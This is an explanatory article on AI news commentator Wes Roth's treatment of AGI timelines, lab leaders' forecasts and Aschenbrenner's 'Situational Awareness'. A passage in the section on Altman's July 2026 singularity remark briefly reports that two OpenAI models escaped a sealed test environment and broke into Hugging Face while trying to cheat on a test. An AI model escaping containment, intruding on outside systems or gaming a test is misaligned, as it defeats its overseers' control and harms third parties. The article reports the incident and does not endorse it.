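# Wes Roth on AGI timelines, superintelligence and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

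## Who is Wes Roth, and how does he present AGI as near?

Wes Roth is a US-based YouTuber who covers news about artificial intelligence. His channel dates from June 2020 and follows the large AI companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia) and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He often discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and presents its arrival as near. On 22 December 2024 the channel had 232,000 subscribers, 401 videos and 27.5 million views, according to vidIQ's *Wes Roth YouTube Channel Stats* (2024). Its subscriber count had grown by almost 9% in the previous thirty days.

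In a typical video, Roth goes through a post on X, a forum comment, a research paper or a clip of someone speaking, and adds his own commentary. He often links his material below the video. The links under *Deepseek R2 and Wan 2.1* (2025), an eleven-minute video on two Chinese models, include a Reuters report and a post on X.

Roth also writes Natural 20, which he calls a "daily AI newsletter with a side of business insights", and its site links to an "AI Mastery Course". He and fellow YouTuber Dylan Curious host an interview podcast, *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious* (2026), which had reached 39 episodes by May 2026. They describe their guests as top experts, researchers and builders. The guests in the episodes that Curious listed for late June and 1 July 2025 on the *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast* page tend to make online videos themselves. One is Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist,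 whose episode is titled "Why ASI Will Outthink Humanity" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

The evidence for Roth's views on AGI comes from a small set of videos, and for several of them it comes from summaries, some written by software. These summaries seldom separate Roth's opinions from the posts he reads aloud, which he may not endorse. They also contain errors, and one gives the writer Gwern's name as both "GW" and "Goron".

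### The vocabulary of the videos

AGI has no settled definition, and some people who use the term most no longer treat it as a single event. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive.

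Many short timelines rest on scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power and data. The extra computing power can go into training a model or into letting a trained model work longer on each answer. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the word can also refer to the speed of that transition. People use this term loosely too. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025), although few people at the time would have agreed that AI had reached human level.

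### "Get ready for the rollout of AGI"

Roth puts the same short description under many of his videos. In it, he offers the latest AI news and invites viewers to learn about language models and "get ready for the rollout of AGI". It appears under the video on the two Chinese models and under one about Google's video generator Veo 3, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Google Deepmind's VIDEOGAME AGI?*

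"Rollout" describes the launch of a product that a company has already built or at least scheduled, so the phrase implies that AGI will arrive and that the only open question is whether viewers will be prepared. It is an instruction to get ready, with no date or definition of AGI, so nobody can check it as they could a forecast of "AGI by 2027." Regular viewers therefore encounter AGI's arrival mostly as a background assumption, and much less often as a claim supported by reasons.

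The titles are more sensational. They include "VIDEOGAME AGI?" and "Open Source DESTROYS \*everyone\*". One from January 2025 is "Researchers STUNNED As AI Improves ITSELF Towards Superintelligence", followed by the quotation "OpenAI have 'broken out'...". Read literally, that last title means that an AI system has begun to improve itself and that experts are amazed.

The video's argument is more tentative, judging by Video Highlight's machine-made summary of *Researchers STUNNED*. Roth discusses a comment, linked under the video, by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The argument is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produce solutions that a lab can use to train the next model, so progress may compound and superintelligence *may* be closer than people thought. The summary also includes reasons for doubt, such as the steeply rising cost of letting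 a model search longer for an answer, and a former OpenAI researcher's recollection of early computer-using agents that did not work. The phrase "broken out" comes from a passage in which Gwern guesses at the mood inside OpenAI. The summary does mention surprise, for example at OpenAI's decision to release some models when it could have kept them for internal use, and at agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that found and exploited glitches in the game's physics.

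So the title presents a conjecture about a training method as something that has happened. It also omits the lab engineers who, in the method the video describes, train one model on the output of another.

Another video's title, which announced the end of human work, also gave a poor idea of its contents. The blog post *"Super Agent" and THE END Of Human Work* (2025) lists these as rumours about OpenAI's coming agents, Mark Zuckerberg's remarks on replacing mid-level engineers, the *potential* for job losses and the need for a balanced approach to AI development.

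Roth is not alone in using titles like this. Another AI channel, TheAIGRID, gave a video the almost identical title *Researchers STUNNED As A.I Improves ITSELF Towards Superintelligence (BEATS o1)*, though its chapter list shows that the subject was a small model trained to do mathematics. Since the two channels used nearly the same wording for different stories, it probably reflects competition for clicks more than the content of either story. Roth's newsletter headlines are mostly plainer, for instance "Top AI Models Are Now Deadlocked in Performance". The contents of his videos are better evidence of his considered view of AGI than their titles.

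### What Roth means by AGI

In Video Highlight's summary of the January 2025 video, AGI is AI that performs at a human level or better and can learn any intellectual task a person can. Roth then turns to a scale from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, that defines the term more precisely.

The scale comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that these involve two separate properties, performance (how well a system does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). They therefore graded systems on a grid of the two. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly limited set, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their ratings, which they call approximate,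 date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | **ChatGPT**, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
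| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, **AlphaGo** | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is superintelligence |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, sits near the top of the narrow column because it plays better than almost any skilled human, and it can do nothing else. ChatGPT sits near the bottom of the general column. It can attempt nearly anything that involves text, but in 2023 it did most of those things no better than an unskilled person might. (Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the first version of the scale, and some accounts still use that name.)

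Morris and colleagues use two rules to rate a general system. First, from Level 2 upwards, they compare it only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares it with people who are literate and fluent in English. Second, the rating describes the system's *minimum* performance over most tasks. The language models of 2023 already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they stayed at Level 1 because they were still weak at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

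The grid also shows why "AGI is near" can mean very different things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, because generality is what counts. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Level 1, and think Level 2 best fits most older ideas of AGI. In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", a definition that Morris and colleagues match to Level 4. A speaker who switches between these definitions can correctly say of the same systems both that AGI has arrived and that it is years away.

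Roth's standing description fits the scale badly in one respect. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system *can* do, whether or not anyone releases it, because law, ethics and business all affect a release. By their definition, AGI could exist for some time before any rollout, or without one. The summary of the January video also doesn't tie Roth to a particular level. It lists ChatGPT and similar models as emerging AGI, mentions debate over whether they qualify as *competent* AGI, and then cites an opinion poll.

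### The 67% poll

In the poll, 67% of respondents said AI was now smarter than the average human, or about 75% of those who gave a definite answer. According to the summary, this suggests that current AI may belong at the Competent level.

Video Highlight names no pollster and gives no sample size, date or question wording, so readers can't tell whether the respondents were a cross-section of a country or the followers of an AI account, which matters a great deal. If both percentages are right, about 22% of respondents disagreed and about 11% gave no definite answer.

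Other surveys suggest that the result is not typical of the general public. In July 2026, a year and a half after the video, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI could think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Leaving out the undecided, as Roth's second figure does, raises the first group only to about 38%. People who use AI a lot rated its reasoning more highly than people who rarely or never use it, which is a reason to expect a high figure from an audience of enthusiasts. A survey from the month of Roth's video supports this. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, found that 49% of the 500 adult language model users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center thought the models were smarter than themselves.

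The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In YouGov's poll, 44% said AI was better than humans on factual questions and 18% said it was worse, while on creativity the figures were 25% and 37%. About 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats were more likely to say so than Republicans, so the answers partly reflected opinions of Trump. In an October 2025 survey reported by Android Central, 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would *never* surpass human intelligence.

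Even if the 67% came from a perfect sample, it would not place any system at Level 2. That level is set at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, measured task by task. "Smarter than the average human" sounds similar, which probably explains the poll's appeal. Most people use AI for only a few things, often the ones it does best, so their general impression is little evidence of how it does on tasks they never try. Those tasks decide the rating, because Morris and colleagues say that showing a system is *not* AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Poll respondents have no reason to look for such failures. The same objection would apply if 67% had said that AI was stupider than the average human.

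The tests that could settle the question did not exist when Roth made the video. Morris and colleagues had deliberately proposed no benchmark and left open what share of tasks a system would have to pass. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers called the levels a "first step" and listed the human mental abilities an AGI should match. They also offered outsiders $200,000 in prizes to help build tests for the five abilities where existing tests were weakest, Fortune (2026) reported.

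## What does he make of the timelines that lab leaders give?

There is no agreed test for AGI, so much of the argument over when it will arrive depends on what the heads of AI companies say. Roth builds whole videos around statements from industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

### Altman in January 2025

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "Near the singularity, unclear which side." The singularity is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. On 5 January he also published a long blog post about OpenAI's progress. Roth covered both in a video titled "Sam Altman's STUNNING New Statement 'EVERYTHING is About to Change'". The phrase quoted in the title appears in neither text.

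In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date for it, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. His next sentence was about 2025, when he thought AI agents "may" begin to "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know".

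The surviving account of Roth's video is a summary by Google's Gemini 1.5, which a blog on AI in higher education reposted as *Watch "Sam Altman's STUNNING New Statement 'EVERYTHING is About to Change'"* (2025). In the summary, Altman predicts agents in the workforce by 2025, without the "may" in his post. Either Roth or Gemini could have dropped it. The summary keeps Altman's remarks on safety and uncertainty but omits the boldest line in the post, his claim to know how to build AGI. It also links the six-word story to the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our reality is a computer simulation. A simpler reading of the story is that people close to such a turning point can't tell whether they have already passed it.

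Some of the technology press did worse. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined Altman's two sentences into a forecast of AGI in 2025 and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

Later that month Altman tried to calm people down, writing on 20 January that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told fans to cut their expectations "100x". In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Nolan (2025) traced the rumours partly to the Gwern comment that Roth discussed in his other January video, *Researchers STUNNED*. Three days before Altman's post, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained of "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

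Neither Altman nor Brown denied that video's main argument that reasoning models could produce useful data for their successors. But according to Video Highlight, Roth also cited Altman's shrinking timelines and suggested that superintelligence might be within reach. Viewers needed the correction to judge that suggestion. The video on "Reflections" came out too early to include it, and the summary of *Researchers STUNNED* doesn't mention it.

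Altman was also calming excitement he had helped create. Nolan notes that fans had been reading meaning into teasers from OpenAI employees while Altman and his staff were promoting their new reasoning models.

### Ten years, even odds and a chart

On 13 December 2025, Roth published "Google DeepMind: The Arrival of AGI", which covered a new forecast by Altman, Legg's views on AGI and a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. No reliable record of Roth's own comments on them has been found, but the original sources show which caveats a viewer needed to hear.

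Altman's forecast came from OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post he had written two days earlier: "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." In September 2024 he had said that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Chris Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen, which gives a range from 2030 to 2038. The new date, the end of 2035, falls inside that range, but Altman had become more certain in the intervening fifteen months. He also expected that, in some sense, daily life and the things people care most about "will change very little", which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a singularity.

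Legg's forecast is more careful because he defines what he is forecasting. He puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover everything the human mind can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

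The Dallas Fed chart looks the most alarming of the three but is the weakest evidence. It comes from *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short June 2025 article by two of the bank's researchers, Wynne and Derr. They plotted US economic output per person from 1870 to 2024 and drew several possible paths to 2050, including one where a benign singularity ends scarcity and output shoots upwards, and another where machines wipe out humanity and output falls to zero.

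Wynne and Derr call both lines "hypothetical" and write that there is "little empirical evidence" for giving much weight to either. In the scenario they find more reasonable, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs. That would make people a few thousand dollars a year better off by 2050 than they would otherwise be. They state that the views are their own and not the Fed's.

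A quick calculation shows that the singularity lines are far from anything in the article's data, where even the most optimistic estimate bends the curve only modestly. Output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year. If AI adds 0.3 points to that for ten years and growth then returns to normal, output ends up about 3% higher than it would have been. Goldman's middle estimate of 1.5 points makes it about 16% higher, and the top of the range, 3 points, makes it about a third higher.

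In Richey's *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist complains that the chart's two lines rest on no model, regression or even spreadsheet. That fairly describes how the lines were drawn, and nothing in the article the chart appeared in suggests otherwise. But the chart misleads when it circulates without its text, because "the Fed" then seems to be giving extinction official consideration.

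### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners across many fields and can work on its own. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he said it could come as early as 2026, a date that Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* called the "kicker". In January 2025 he gave a timeline of two to three years.

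He held to this a year later. At Davos in January 2026, he said that Nobel-level systems could emerge in 2026 or 2027 because AI was getting better at coding and research and could speed up its own development, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a similar date of 2027 for AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who shared the stage at Davos, was more cautious. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, since the natural sciences were proving harder to automate than coding and mathematics.

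Roth devoted a video to *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Amodei published that month. The video's title, "Almost UNIMAGINABLE Power", quotes its source fairly this time. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough to use it. Roth linked the essay below the video. Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the video, also titled *Almost UNIMAGINABLE Power*, is mostly about the essay's account of the risks.

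In the summary, Amodei is "emphasizing" that powerful AI will arrive within one to two years. Amodei himself was less definite, saying it could be as little as one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. Roth seems to have treated the date as an open question, because the summary ends with him asking viewers whether powerful AI could emerge as early as 2027 and whether current safety measures are good enough. No comment by Roth has turned up on Amodei's January 2025 forecast or his November 2026 post about pacing the frontier.

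### How the forecasts had fared by December 2026

| Forecast | Date implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Partly met, mainly in software |
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Open, since he set no latest date |
| Amodei, January 2025: powerful AI in two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due |
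| Legg, December 2025: 50% chance of minimal AGI | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, January 2026: 50% chance of human-level AI | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman, December 2025: superintelligence "almost certain" | End of 2035 | Not yet due |

Most of these forecasts can't be judged yet, and the one whose date has passed was hedged with "may". There is some evidence about whether they are on course. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview from early 2026, concludes that progress had roughly matched Amodei's expectations, give or take a year or two, and that coding had gone faster. In the interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei still put his "country of geniuses in a data center" a few years away. A year or two is a small error for a technology forecast, but it is as long as the whole period he had allowed.

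Altman's expectations about what AI would be *able* to do have held up well. In September 2025 he said that within a couple of years AI might make scientific discoveries that people could not make alone, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). By May 2026 Buchannon and Roth's newsletter was running the headline "OpenAI's Internal Model Discovers New Math".

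He predicted AI's effects less accurately. In mid-2025 he warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish. In May 2026 he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. A chief executive can evidently know what a model can do without knowing how quickly employers will reorganise around it.

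In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group replies that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, also rejected the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

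Part of the dispute is about what "singularity" means. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word, meant an unmistakable break, and expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal. He had already written in June 2025 that humanity had passed the "event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself. Kahn (2025) says in *Past the event horizon?* that people on social media hotly debated this claim. Under Altman's definition, every new ability counts as evidence that the singularity is under way, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

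It is clearer that models fall short of stricter terms such as superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability in *nearly every* field. In September Altman told Axios (2026) that the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but in July the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) had found that they still struggled with complex real-world work, such as running a café and shop with its staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

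### Are lab leaders good witnesses?

The best reason to listen to lab leaders is that they see models before anyone else does. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. Seeing models early helps with forecasts over months, but much less with forecasts for 2035, which depend on models that no lab has built yet.

Lab leaders also need investors to believe in the future they describe. Fortune's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (2026) noted that both men softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to go public. The timing is suspicious, but the job losses they forecast had also not appeared, which is a good reason to change one's mind. That same week, however, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah still spoke of "a real possibility" that AI would displace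 human labour on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) criticised the two labs for spreading hype and doom that left the public almost unable to judge what was coming.

A commercial motive doesn't make a statement insincere. Fortune (2026) made this point about "The Adolescence of Technology", in which Amodei repeatedly offers the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as a protection against various risks. He may well believe that it protects against them, and the constitution also sets his product apart from its competitors.

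Money is a poor explanation for Legg's date in particular. He has given 2028 as his median forecast for decades, according to Fortune (2025), so he settled on it long before investors were paying for such predictions. It can't easily explain the spread of dates either, since Hassabis and Amodei both need large sums for computing and still disagreed by several years in January 2026. (By May, Hassabis had moved closer: Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) has him saying that AGI could come in four years or even sooner.)

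Selection also skews lab leaders' timelines. People who think AGI is near are the most likely to found a company to build it, so founders who agree on an early date don't count as several independent experts. A channel that gets its forecasts mainly from lab leaders will end up with short timelines even if every leader is honest.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra attention. The clearest example is Altman's post of 20 January 2025, in which he told his most enthusiastic customers to expect far less. Roth's newsletter reported the later retreat on jobs under the same headline as The Decoder. The Decoder added in its first sentence that the retreat came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs".

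## What does he take from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"?

In his January 2025 video *Researchers STUNNED*, Roth drew on *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published on 4 June 2024. The series gives 2027 as the date for AGI and explains how Aschenbrenner reached it, whereas lab leaders usually give a date without explaining it.

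Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He worked for the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, and then for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company considered this a leak.

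He also runs a fund that invests on the essays' thesis. He launched it alongside them, and by October 2025 it was a $1.5 billion hedge fund, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He therefore gains when investors find his argument convincing. The fund's success would be poor evidence for his AGI date, because a bet on AI spending can make money during a building boom whether or not AGI follows.

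### Counting the OOMs

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner uses OOMs to measure "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, he counts it as one OOM, just as if the lab had bought ten times as many chips.

The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, projects two trends forward. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for 15 years, and algorithms had improved at about the same rate. The best evidence for the rate of algorithmic improvement comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, partly because the leading labs no longer publish their efficiency gains.

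Half an OOM is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Each year, hardware multiplies effective compute by 3.2 and algorithms multiply it by 3.2 again, which makes ten. Since OOMs are exponents, we can add them, so 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM a year, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) in four years.

Aschenbrenner's own best guess is ten times higher.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Trend over four years | His forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
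|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs (10,000 times) | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 (100,000 times) |

With Aschenbrenner's best guess for algorithms, reaching 5 OOMs requires 3 from computing power. That would take a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion, which he considered plausible but less likely than a smaller one. Some of the gap arises because he describes the period as four years, when it is nearly five from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. Over that time, the trend alone gives about 4.8 OOMs.

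The extra OOM matters because he forecasts a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Five OOMs is within the range for that first jump, but four is just short of it.

The sum leaves out "unhobbling", his word for removing limits on a model's usefulness. One example is letting a model work through a maths problem step by step instead of answering immediately. On a set of multi-step tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5%. Further training and better tools raised this to nearly 40% with the same underlying model.

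Aschenbrenner expected three more gains of this kind by 2027. Models would learn the background to a job as a new employee does, use a computer as people do, and work on a problem for much longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months of human thought. Together, these gains would produce a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new colleague.

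### From a number to "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner gets from OOMs to AGI by comparing models to students. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If about five OOMs took AI from preschool to high school, he reasons, another five should take it about as far again, to models that outperform people with PhDs. With enough unhobbling, those models could also do the experts' jobs.

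He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is much more demanding than Shane Legg's "minimal AGI".

OOMs measure the inputs to a model, so the argument also needs a link between inputs and ability. There is good evidence for part of that link, since scores on many tests rise predictably with effective compute. But no test has a scale that runs from "preschooler" to "PhD". Aschenbrenner assigned school years to the models by impression, after seeing them, and equal numbers of OOMs need not correspond to equal numbers of school years. He himself calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed".

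*Situational Awareness* also explains why the trend might break. Labs were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens, while a large public archive of the internet held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, though he expected the labs to find a way round the shortage.

Aschenbrenner also accepts that the trends he extrapolates can't continue for long. Spending can't keep growing at this rate once a cluster costs a trillion dollars, and chips can be specialised for AI only once. If this rapid scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, it "might be a long way out".

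### A hundred million researchers

The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts where the first one ends, with a system that can do an AI researcher's job. A lab would need to train only one such system and could then copy it. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. Each copy could read every paper on machine learning and learn from what all the others had tried, and before long the copies might work at 10 or even 100 times human speed.

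A leading lab has a few hundred researchers, so the copies would supply roughly a million times more research effort. He thinks this would make algorithms improve only about ten times faster. At 0.5 OOMs a year, a decade of progress comes to 5 OOMs. Fitting that into one year would mean another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from expert level. Such a rapid rise, driven by AI that improves AI, is usually called an intelligence explosion.

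The speed-up is so much smaller than the added effort mainly because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and copying them doesn't create more chips. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck. He argues that the copies would waste less computing power, since they would choose experiments better and avoid bugs. Colleagues at AI labs told him that this alone could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

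Good ideas also get harder to find, an objection Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. On his trend, algorithms improve a hundredfold in four years, and he guesses that a leading lab's research effort grew no more than tenfold in that time. If a hundredfold improvement lets a lab run 100 times more automated researchers, and the next hundredfold improvement needs only ten times more, the process can sustain itself.

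The calculation gives the researchers too much credit. On Aschenbrenner's own figures, the computing power used for training also grew about a hundredfold in four years, and some of the progress must have come from that. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed about the same. His friend James Bradbury similarly objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading labs, probably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics worked on the wrong problems and didn't know the labs' unpublished methods. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much faster a lab would move with more staff and the same chips.

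In 2025 the research organisation Forethought also argued that soon after AI could fully automate AI research, it would be possible to run vastly more automated researchers than there are human ones. The dispute is mostly about how much the automated researchers could achieve with limited computing power, rather than how many could run.

Aschenbrenner also sketches a slower path, in which AI would speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, at least three times in 2027–28 and at least ten times in 2028–29. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that labs and investors were increasingly organising around the possibility that this loop was beginning to close. Their plans reflect expectations, which are weaker evidence than a measured speed-up.

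### Security, China and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and compares it to the technological edge that helped about 500 Spaniards conquer the Aztec empire. In a later essay of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that AI labs compare their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should be preparing for China's Ministry of State Security. Spies could steal the labs' algorithmic secrets years before AGI exists. He wants the US government to take over the leading labs' work in a national effort he calls "The Project". Kannegieter, whose objections to the forecast appear below, warns that leaders who believe such a contest is existential and only a few years away could justify almost anything to win it.

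### What Roth uses

Roth discusses Aschenbrenner near the end of *Researchers STUNNED*, in a passage about what happens when AI can do AI research. According to Video Highlight's summary, he praises Aschenbrenner and describes up to millions of clones doing research at the same time, each benefiting from what the others learn. The second essay in "Situational Awareness" makes this argument. Earlier, the summary includes another of that essay's main points without naming Aschenbrenner, which is that automating AI research alone would be enough to transform the world.

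According to the summary, Roth also compared Aschenbrenner to Einstein "in terms of genius", but this may be garbled. The summary spells the name "Ashen Brenner", and no transcript has turned up to check it against. In the second essay, Aschenbrenner says only that Einstein could not have built a semiconductor industry alone, whereas a billion superintelligent scientists and engineers could make extraordinary advances. To convey the power of copying, he asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a leading OpenAI researcher. Roth may have used Einstein in the same way, as an example of a genius worth copying, and the software may have mistakenly applied the comparison to Aschenbrenner.

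The idea of the clones can mislead without the numbers. Aschenbrenner estimates that they would make progress ten times faster. According to the summary, they lead to "exponential" learning and improvement, and a viewer could easily conclude that a million researchers would make progress a million times faster. The summary is too patchy to show whether Roth gave Aschenbrenner's figure, discussed the shortage of chips or explained how Aschenbrenner arrived at 2027.

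In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that language models still lacked an equivalent of the second stage of AlphaGo's training, in which the program improved by playing against itself. In the video, seven months later, Roth presented reasoning models as a possible way to supply it. No video by Roth about the essays has been found from June 2024, the month they came out.

### How the argument has held up

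The most detailed early criticism came from Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, on the national-security site Lawfare. He identified four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that data would not run short and that researchers would solve hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). He also cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect a 50% chance of automating work like their own until 2060.

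His objection to the schoolchild comparison is still a good one. High-school students can drive, and people can trust them not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 beat most of them in exams but was much worse at many ordinary jobs, so ranking both on a single scale hides the weaknesses that matter most to an employer. Models in 2026 were still uneven in this way, as Rob Wiblin's café and shop example showed.

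The claim that language models "can't reason" has not held up. Kannegieter pointed out that GPT-4 got at most 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles, while people averaged 84%. These results fairly described the models of mid-2024, but he took them as signs of a limit in the technology itself. Reasoning models have since gone far beyond that limit, as OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics showed.

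Both men were partly right about data. Kannegieter noted that AlphaGo could learn from its own games because every game of Go has a clear winner, while most real tasks have no such clear result. Tasks in mathematics and programming often do, since a computer can check a proof or run a program, and models have improved especially quickly in those fields. Good practice material is harder to generate for work that can't be marked automatically, or for skills that experts have never written down.

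Hallucinations are a particular problem for the copied researchers because errors accumulate over a long project. If an automated researcher got 99% of its steps right and never caught its mistakes, it would complete a hundred-step project without an error only about 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner expected models to learn to check their own work, which would improve those odds. But Kannegieter counted only one mention of hallucination in his 165 pages.

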